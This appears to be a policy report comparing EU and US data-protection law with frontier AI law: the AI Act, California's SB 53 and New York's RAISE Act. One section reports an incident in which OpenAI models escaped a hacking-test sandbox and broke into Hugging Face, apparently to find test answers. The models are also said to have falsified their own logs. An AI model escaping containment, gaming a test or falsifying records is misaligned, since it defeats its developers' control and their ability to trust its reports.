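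Most of the rest of the AI Act comes from product-safety law. The Act calls a system high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it serves one of a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring. Before selling the system, the provider must manage its risks, document it and show that it conforms to the rules. Technical standards explain how to comply, independent "notified bodies" check some of the systems, and national market surveillance authorities can act against those that break the rules. EU rules for lifts work in much the same way. Siegmann and Anderljung treat both data protection and the CE mark, which certifies that a product meets European safety rules, as precedents for the AI Act.

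### The rules for the most capable models

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. It did not class foundation models as high-risk, though Siegmann and Anderljung thought in August 2022 that legislators might add requirements for them. The call for a "GDPR for AI" had led to a bill with no specific rules for the models that now cause the most concern.

On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council adopted a negotiating position that included provisions on general-purpose AI. Parliament added duties for foundation models in June 2023. Negotiators developed the separate category for models with "systemic risk" only in the last months of negotiation. France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 for leaving foundation models to codes of conduct, mostly out of concern for European AI companies, but negotiators agreed on binding rules the following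 month.

Under those rules, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its capabilities or number of users.

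The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. A code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply, adds the detail. It asks for a safety framework and names four risks that every signatory must examine:

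- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation of people

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

Hardly any of this depends on the GDPR. The compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, so a model trained entirely on chemistry papers and public code crosses it at the same point as one trained on private messages. The AI Act's preamble mentions harm to privacy as a possible systemic risk, but only in a long list that includes weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

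The AI Act's frontier rules more closely resemble the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, than the GDPR. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks and undergo audits, and puts them under the Commission's supervision. According to the European Union's 2026 regulation, the amended AI Act uses those assessments as the starting point when a very large platform has an AI system built into it. The GDPR contributed only some experience with turnover-based fines and perhaps the existence of the bill in which legislators put the frontier rules.

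### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Before August 2025 the EU had no AI-specific duties on these models, and data regulators did the most to fill the gap. Italy's brief ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was the most dramatic example. It followed a software bug on 20 March that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

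Ten days after the bug, the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It found that the company had not told people what data it collected and had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models (La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali*, 2023). OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In April the regulator said it would suspend the limits if OpenAI adopted certain measures by the end of the month (Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*), and the service returned on 28 April.

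No AI statute existed that could have worked faster. The order also had force, because OpenAI had to change its practices or lose a market of nearly 60 million people.

The later fine was less successful, as the Court of Rome annulled it. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, as Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) describes. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, the Garante alleged that OpenAI had failed to report the March 2023 breach, lacked a legal basis for training, had an inadequate privacy policy, did not verify users' ages and had not run an information campaign that the regulator had ordered earlier.

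The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. In *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds*, Rijo explains that the court held that Italy lost jurisdiction when OpenAI established an Irish subsidiary in 2024. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI broke the law when it trained its models.

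PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* calls this the only GDPR fine ever imposed on the launch of a generative AI product. That overlooks the €5 million fine the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika. Of the two fines, only the first was against a frontier developer, and it no longer stands.

The breaches also show the limits of the Garante's powers. All five concern what OpenAI did with people's information, what it told them or whether it checked their ages, and none concerns what the model itself could do.

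### The Data Protection Board's opinion on AI models

National data regulators meet in the European Data Protection Board, which tries to keep their interpretations consistent. In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the Board issued Opinion 28/2024, which dealt with three questions about AI models.

The first was whether a trained model contains personal data. Developers had argued that a model holds only numbers. The Board decided that regulators must judge case by case, and that a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals from it or obtain such data through ordinary queries.

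The Board then considered whether a developer can train on personal data without consent by relying on "legitimate interest", one of the GDPR's legal grounds for processing personal data. It accepted this in principle, provided the developer shows that its interest is lawful, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's rights do not override it. The outcome depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, so it may differ between a post on a public forum and a private message.

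The last question was what happens to a model that a developer trained unlawfully. The Board said that regulators could impose fines, order the deletion of unlawfully processed data or, if milder measures would not work, order the deletion of the model.

That last remedy, deleting a model, is on paper stronger than almost anything in frontier AI law. The opinion also supports the argument that a data-security duty can cover model weights. But the Board accepts that the GDPR no longer applies to the operation of a model once it is truly anonymous, however dangerous the model may be. A regulator with the power to delete models would therefore delete a dangerous one only by chance.

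### The Irish bottleneck and the AI Office

The judgment in Rome depended on the GDPR's one-stop shop. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment, and that regulator leads any cross-border case. Other authorities can object to a draft decision, and the Board settles disputes. The system was meant to spare companies 27 parallel investigations. Because Google, Meta and Apple all have their European headquarters in Ireland, the regulator of a country of about five million people became responsible for a large share of the world's biggest data cases.

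Complaints followed that Irish enforcement was slow and lenient. PPC Land writes that scholars, privacy advocates and regulators from Germany to France have documented these problems for years. For example, in August 2020 the Irish regulator opened an inquiry into Meta's transfers of European data to the United States. It decided the case in May 2023 with a record fine of €1.2 billion, which it had not wanted to impose but the Board instructed it to.

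Ireland's record on AI is better than its reputation. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts, and X agreed within days to suspend the training. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* (Gupta, 2024) reports that Irish scrutiny of OpenAI also continues. The deeper problem is that a company can change its lead regulator by moving its main establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy's Garante acted in 2023, so any national authority could proceed against it. A year later it had one in Dublin, and the Italian investigation eventually came to nothing.

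The AI Act avoids this problem for frontier models. The Commission has exclusive power over general-purpose models, so it makes no difference whether a developer sets up in Dublin, Paris or outside Europe. Legislators may have learned from Ireland, and some surely had it in mind, because the complaints were well known by 2023. If so, the GDPR would have helped frontier AI oversight by showing what to avoid.

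There is little evidence, though, that Ireland influenced the AI Office. The AI Act's preamble justifies central supervision by the need to make the best use of expertise and synergies at EU level, and doesn't mention Ireland. That reason would be enough by itself. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and few people know how to test whether a model can evade its developer's control. Spreading those people over 27 national authorities would make little sense even if every data regulator in Europe worked perfectly. The Digital Services Act had also already put the Commission in charge of the largest platforms, which set a precedent for the AI Office. It is plausible that Ireland had an influence, most likely through that law, but this is a guess.

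Centralising oversight in the AI Office creates its own bottleneck, because the office needs enough qualified people. The European Union's 2026 regulation calls on the Commission to give it adequate money and enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, which suggests that the office lacked money, expert staff or both.

### Overlap, burden and the Digital Omnibus

An earlier data law can also hinder AI law. A bank that wants to check whether its credit software treats applicants of different ethnic origins unfairly needs to know their ethnic origin. The GDPR classes this as a special category of data, which companies may process only under narrow exceptions. The original AI Act therefore permitted the use of such data for bias checks, but only by providers of high-risk systems, so a bank that bought its software from another company was not covered. The 2026 amendments extended the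 permission to users of high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models, with strict safeguards to keep it compliant with the GDPR.

Companies have complained about the combined weight of these laws for years. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness criticised "inconsistent and restrictive regulations", and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Digital Omnibus responded to complaints about complicated and overlapping data rules, according to White & Case (2026). The Commission estimated that the whole package would save businesses €5 billion. Some critics blame the regulators more than the text of the law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that data authorities interpreted the GDPR so broadly that it became a "law of everything", and that they would read new exemptions narrowly.

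On 19 November 2025, the Commission published the Digital Omnibus as two bills, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the GDPR and related data and cybersecurity rules. *Possible Overlaps Between Different Legal Acts in the Field of Digital Legislation* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, separates the parts that only simplify administration from those that change safeguards in substance. The distinction matters because "simplification" can describe either replacing two forms with one or reducing protection.

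The AI bill moved fast: negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The bill postponed the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, by 16 months to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties on high-risk systems built into regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

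Frontier developers got no such extension. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the amendments do not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The AI Office's full enforcement role also kept its start date of 2 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery.

The amendments strengthened the AI Office. It now has exclusive authority over most AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group makes both, so it generally supervises both a developer's model and the chatbot the developer sells. It can inspect remotely or on site. If a national authority asks it to act against one of these systems, it must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it won't. A similar deadline might have helped in some of Ireland's data cases.

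The European Union's 2026 regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards, national authorities and the arrangements for checking that systems conform. These all belong to the product-safety side of the AI Act. The rules for frontier models could keep their date partly because they relied on a code of practice, which experts drafted in less than a year, and on one regulator in Brussels. Despite the many complaints about overlap with the GDPR, the data law was therefore at most a secondary cause of the postponement, and the postponed duties were not those that address severe risks.

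The GDPR bill has moved much more slowly. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, the camps in Parliament were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026). Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the bill (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*), and final negotiations can start only once Parliament has a position. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned (*Digitaler Omnibus*).

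The Council's text would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. It would also clarify the legal ground for training AI on personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Developers could process some sensitive data when they build and operate AI systems, with safeguards the Council added, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the change creates "massive loopholes for AI".

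If the bill passes in this form, a regulator in the Garante's position would find it harder to argue that a developer had no legal basis for training. That would weaken the main tool Europe had against model developers in 2023, but not the frontier rules, because the AI Act's duties to evaluate a model and reduce its systemic risks do not depend on how the developer obtained its data. The loss would have mattered far more before those duties took effect in August 2025.

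### Without the GDPR

Without the GDPR, the EU would still have had the weaker 1995 data protection directive and a right to data protection in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, and it would probably still have regulated AI. Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, argue that both the GDPR and the AI Act grew out of a long European habit of managing risk and keeping a union of many states stable, and that the language of rights is mostly a means to this end. Most scholars instead see a commitment to fundamental rights as the driving force. On either account the two laws have a common cause, so the order in which they passed does not show that the GDPR led to the AI Act.

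The strongest argument that the GDPR helped is that it may well have brought the AI bill forward. Its prestige gave leaders such as von der Leyen a slogan and a reason to believe that Europe could set rules for the world. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the bill was already halfway through the legislative process, so legislators could amend it instead of starting again. If the Commission had first proposed a bill in early 2023 and adoption had taken the same 38 months, Europe's frontier rules would have become law in the spring of 2026 at the earliest, almost two years later than they did.

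It is uncertain how much of that head start came from the GDPR. The Commission had other reasons to propose an AI law in 2021, including the fear that member states would write conflicting ones, which had also prompted the data directive three decades earlier. The frontier rules could have been added just as well to a bill on product safety alone, because they rest on the same treaty article as such a bill and need none of the GDPR's content. The European record fits the claim that a data law is helpful, mainly because the GDPR made an AI bill more likely to be ready in time. The record gives little support to the claim that a data law is necessary, but it cannot rule that out, because the EU has had one since 1995.

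## California: privacy law in 2018, frontier AI law in 2025

California is the main American example of a jurisdiction that passed privacy law first. It enacted the CCPA in 2018 and SB 53, the country's first frontier AI statute, in 2025. The drafters of SB 53 took very little from privacy law. This is easier to see in California because SB 53 was written as a separate law, while European legislators added their frontier rules to a bill already under way.

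| Date | Data law | Frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Legislature passes the CCPA | |
| November 2020 | Voters amend the CCPA and create a privacy agency | |
| July 2022 | Agency misses its deadline for new rules | |
| February 2024 | | State senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom signs AB 1008 and AB 2013 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | | Expert group publishes its report |
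| September 2025 | State approves the agency's rules on automated decisions | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | AB 2013 begins to apply | SB 53 begins to apply |
| January 2027 | Duties on automated decisions begin to apply | |

### The CCPA and its agency

Legislators passed the CCPA quickly because they faced a ballot initiative on privacy. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, had gathered enough signatures to put it to voters in November 2018, but agreed to withdraw it if legislators passed a comparable law by 28 June. They did so in about a week, without a dissenting vote. From January 2020, Californians could find out what data a company held on them, have it deleted and refuse its sale.

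Mactaggart returned to the voters in 2020 with Proposition 24, which strengthened the CCPA and created the California Privacy Protection Agency. About 56% voted for it. The measure required the agency to write rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits by 1 July 2022.

The agency missed that deadline by more than three years. It opened formal rulemaking on the three subjects in November 2024, and the state approved the final text on 23 September 2025, six days before Newsom signed SB 53. *Back to the Future, Part II*, a commentary by the law firm Constangy written while the board was still working on the package, says the process had taken so long that AI had overtaken much of its original scope. Businesses that already use software for the covered decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, more than six years after the vote.

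The agency also narrowed the rules before finalising them. The 2024 draft applied to software that substantially helps a person decide, while the final version applies only to software that replaces or nearly replaces human judgement. If a recruiter understands a program's ranking of applicants, weighs it against other information and has the authority to overrule it, the program falls outside the rules. The agency dropped both its coverage of behavioural advertising and a proposed right to refuse the use of one's information to train certain systems. Business groups had objected to the cost, and Newsom urged the agency in April 2025 to narrow the draft.

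The remaining rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business must tell people in advance that it uses such software, explain the result on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. An AI company that uses its own model to hire staff has these duties as an employer, but not as the model's developer.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, tried to regulate developers directly with SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of his later bill, summarises the terms. A developer would have needed safety protocols before training began, including a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have had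 to hire an outside auditor. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen these requirements.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He mentioned privacy only in passing and didn't name or ask for a privacy statute. He listed risks to online privacy among the problems that other bills dealt with, and he faulted SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses "sensitive data".

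That last criticism applies the standards of privacy and automated-decision law to a frontier bill. It is weak evidence, though, that years of privacy law had taught officials in Sacramento to look for risk only in sensitive data and decisions about people, which would mean the CCPA had a delaying effect. Europe's AI Act also started from the uses of AI, so the idea was not unique to California, and a year later Newsom signed a frontier law that leaves out the same factors.

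After the veto he convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summed up their approach as "trust but verify". They wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, outsiders to evaluate models, and whistleblowers to be protected. They also proposed an incident-reporting system combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. To warn against secrecy, they cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer.

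### What SB 53 requires

Wiener's second bill follows much of that advice. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's computing threshold and defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above it. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size because a small firm can build a dangerous model, and business groups quoted that warning when opposing the bill.

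A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and of any outside evaluators' part in them, by the time it releases a new model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses internally
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury
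- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against them

Smaller frontier developers publish a much less detailed report on each model, but they must also report incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. Only large developers are liable for the Act's civil penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The statute sets no standard for acceptable risk, so developers can make their frameworks as strict or as lax as they choose.

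Amendments weakened the bill before it passed. According to the Assembly committee, they removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, and took away the attorney general's power to update who is covered. CSIS found that the audit requirement was added only in July 2025, so it lasted about two months. The Assembly passed the final text by 45 votes to 7.

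### What the CCPA contributed

An existing regulator is probably the most obvious benefit of a data law, but SB 53 gives California's privacy agency no role. Developers send incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which already housed the state's cybersecurity centre. The attorney general enforces the Act, and the Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether its definitions still fit. The final version of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, also gave the privacy agency no role and would have relied on a new board. The agency's record made it a poor candidate for urgent work, since it took almost five years to finish its rules on automated decisions, while the legislature wrote and passed two frontier bills in under 20 months.

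The CCPA is more likely to have helped the attorney general's office prepare for AI oversight, because the office has enforced it since 2020 and knows how to investigate technology companies. But the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state's Department of Justice could not absorb the extra work and asked for eight new posts in its consumer protection section, at about $2 million a year. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an "AI accountability program", according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The CCPA may have given the state some experienced lawyers, but not a team ready to judge a safety framework.

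The CCPA contributed even less to the text of SB 53, which uses none of the CCPA's definitions or powers and never mentions personal information. The closest match is the revenue test, which has almost the same wording in both statutes, but that wording is a stock phrase.

California's 2002 data-breach law would have been a more useful model for SB 53, but the drafters departed from it on the points that matter most. The 2002 law requires a company to tell people when an intruder acquires their unencrypted personal information, such as social security numbers, even if nobody has been harmed yet. Under SB 53, a company must report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it results in death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The state also posts notices of larger data breaches online, but SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public records law.

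The people who argued for SB 53 did not appeal to privacy law either. The sponsors, three advocacy groups, relied on the expert report and on what AI companies had already promised to do. Anthropic wrote in support that the bill would make existing voluntary practices compulsory, and that AI would keep developing whether or not Washington reached consensus. The Assembly committee names SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the expert report as the bill's inspirations. In his signing statement, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes, Newsom stressed the lack of a federal framework. These omissions are weak evidence that privacy law played no part, since legislators rarely credit a seven-year-old statute for their confidence. Some privacy groups, such as Oakland Privacy, supported the bill, so the campaign had at least some help from people who cared about data law.

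Privacy law's most practical contribution to frontier AI oversight may be still to come. Legislators removed audits from SB 53, but the privacy agency's new rules require large handlers of personal information to have an annual cybersecurity audit. The auditor must be independent but can be an employee. Companies with more than $100 million in revenue have to complete their first audit by April 2028, and a developer whose chatbot serves millions of Californians will almost certainly be among them. The audit covers systems that protect personal information, but if the same controls guard the model's weights, the auditor will also test some of that protection.

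### Where data law reaches models directly

On 28 September 2024, the day before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed two bills that apply data law to AI models themselves.

AB 1008, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, amended the CCPA to specify that personal information can exist in many formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. The CCPA therefore applies if a chatbot can produce someone's private phone number from its training data. This rule is more direct than the case-by-case test that European regulators adopted three months later.

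The developer's duty is much less clear if she asks for deletion. Her phone number isn't stored in one place in the model, so an engineer can't simply erase it. The developer could retrain the model without it, at great expense, or add a filter that blocks the answer but leaves the information in the weights. AB 1008 doesn't specify which is enough. The CCPA also excludes publicly available information, which may cover much of what developers collect from the web.

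AB 1008's more relevant consequence for frontier AI oversight is that it strengthens the argument that data-security law covers model weights, because the CCPA requires reasonable security for personal information. SB 53 addresses weight security more directly by requiring large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

Since January 2026, AB 2013, by Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, has required developers that offer generative AI to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources and whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information as defined in the CCPA. The requirement applies to systems released since January 2022, with no threshold for computing power or revenue.

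The official digest of SB 53 opens with this duty as its example of existing AI law. If any data law was a forerunner of SB 53, then, it was probably AB 2013, which, like SB 53, makes developers publish documents on their own websites. But AB 2013 passed in 2024, after the legislature had approved SB 1047, so it can't have prompted the move into frontier regulation. It also has no penalty clause of its own and doesn't require developers to assess what their models can do.

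### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 was seriously tested within seven months. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test of their hacking skills. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions.

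OpenAI did not have to report the hack to the state. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, mostly death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

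KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. The exemption seems narrower, since it covers only evaluations designed to bring out such deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, so the incident was at least arguably reportable. A reporting duty modelled on the breach law and triggered by unauthorised access would have avoided this dispute.

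Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Later in August OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) also urges the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

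Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Both are sympathetic to the bill, but its outside audits were due to begin in 2026, so an auditor might at least have been examining OpenAI's safeguards that summer. Instead, outside researchers investigated only because OpenAI let them, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

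Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that poor security practices had made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

SB 53 allows a fine even where no incident report was due, if a large developer broke its own safety framework or misled the public about it. Bonta can also use older laws. When he opened the investigation, he said he was watching whether AI companies obey state law on data security, privacy and consumer protection, among other subjects, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. A claim under data-security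 law would depend on what the models broke into, but if it succeeded, it would be the best evidence yet that data law can help to police a frontier developer.

### Experience or habit

One explanation for California's record is that the CCPA gave legislators the skill and confidence to regulate AI. The Assembly's privacy committee examined SB 53 in detail and later held the hearing on the OpenAI hack, and its chair had already amended the CCPA to deal with AI. Constangy points out that AI law generally has taken ideas such as impact assessments and transparency from privacy law. Legislators had also seen the technology industry survive a law it disliked.

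The history of the CCPA makes this less convincing. Legislators passed it in a week to avoid a ballot fight, and voters, not legislators, created the agency. The privacy committee is also older than the CCPA, and Ed Chau, the law's author, chaired the committee at the time. The committee's experience may well have helped with SB 53, but California would probably have had such a committee without the CCPA.

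The other explanation is that California regulates technology early, regardless of which law comes first. It set the country's first tailpipe emission standards in 1966 and passed the first state data-breach law in 2002. Three months after the CCPA, it banned bots from posing as people to sell things or influence votes. Newsom wrote in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state, which gives legislators a reason to act and unusual power over the industry. This explanation fits the evidence better, and it accounts for the CCPA and SB 53 without assuming that one led to the other.

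Privacy law may have helped less directly, by freeing legislators to work on other things. Once Proposition 24 had given an agency the job of writing rules on automated decisions, the long argument over those rules took place mostly outside the legislature and did not hold up SB 1047 or SB 53. The only delay that can be dated is the year between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, and his reasons for the veto had little to do with privacy law.

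New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws without a general privacy law. *The new frontier*, by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, describes how New York amended its law to bring it close to California's SB 53. New York could therefore borrow from SB 53 without first passing a privacy law like the CCPA.

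## New York and Illinois: frontier AI laws without a general privacy law

New York's governor signed a frontier AI law in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed one in July 2026. Neither state had a comprehensive privacy law. If that is right, a state can pass a frontier AI law without first passing a comprehensive privacy law.

Twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws at the end of 2025, according to JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* (2025). Louisiana, Oklahoma, Alabama and Vermont added theirs in the first half of 2026, according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). New York and Illinois are in neither group. Both legislatures had finished their regular sessions when Venable's update appeared in July, so either state is unlikely to pass a general privacy law before the end of the year.

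### The data laws each state did have

New York's SHIELD Act of 2019 requires any business that holds certain private information about New Yorkers, such as Social Security numbers, to protect it with reasonable safeguards. It also broadened the state's breach notification rules. It does not give people a right to see their data, have it deleted or stop its sale.

The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) has a stricter security rule for the industries it supervises. Since 2017, banks, insurers and other financial companies have had to meet cybersecurity standards and certify every year that they comply, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*. They must also notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that a reportable cybersecurity incident has occurred. DFS amended the rule in 2023 to require automated vulnerability scans and stricter access controls, according to Cooley's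 *Rhode Island Enacts New Financial Institutions Cybersecurity Law With Immediate Effect* (2025). The rule does not cover AI developers that offer no financial services.

In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting their fingerprints or face scans. People can sue for at least $1,000, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. The Clearview AI settlement that Kak cited to Congress also resolved claims under this law. A separate Illinois statute requires companies to keep personal information reasonably secure and to tell people about breaches.

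Both states tried to go further. A New York Privacy Act, first introduced in 2019, would have made companies responsible for people's data much as a trustee is for their money, and would have let individuals sue. The state Senate passed a later version in 2023, but it died in the Assembly. In January 2025 the legislature passed a narrower bill on health data. MultiState (2026), which tracks state legislation, lists that bill among failed proposals. A year later Governor Kathy Hochul proposed that data brokers, which trade in personal information, register annually with DFS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers to Face Transparency Rules Under NY Governor’s Plan* (2026).

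Illinois legislators introduced a Right to Know Act in 2017 and a Data Transparency and Privacy Act in 2019, but neither became law. Companies that had paid large settlements over biometric data had a reason to oppose another privacy law, though it is hard to say how much that mattered.

If New York or Illinois had insisted on passing a general privacy law first, it would probably have no frontier AI law today. New York's general privacy bill has been around for more than seven years without passing, while its frontier AI bill took nine months from introduction to signature. A privacy-first rule might have forced a privacy bill through, but that seems unlikely given how long the disputes had already lasted.

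### The RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2025, and both houses passed it in June. Wiener did not add the main safety duties to California's SB 53 until July. The New York sponsors could, however, draw on California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed the previous September.

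Their bill was much tougher than the final law. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra. An early version also required an annual independent audit. The developer would have had to publish a summary and send it to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). CSIS reports that the audit requirement met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed law.

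Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. New York governors often use these "chapter amendments" to rewrite bills they might otherwise veto. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". Technology companies had lobbied her hard. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), the agreed law does not go substantively further than SB 53. Hochul presented that as an advantage, saying in an announcement quoted in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* that the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and gives the leading technology states a common benchmark.

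She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The text published by the New York State Senate repeals the entire December version and replaces it with a new article, so the bill legislators passed in June 2025 never took effect. The new law requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which California's rules spread to other states.

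New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Large developers in New York must also file a disclosure statement that names their main owners, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). But New York left out the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53.

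The shorter deadline is less of an improvement than it looks, because New York defines a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does, with the same emphasis on death and injury and the same exemption for certain tests. A developer could argue under either state's law that it did not have to report a hack like the one OpenAI's models carried out in July 2026.

### A financial regulator for frontier AI

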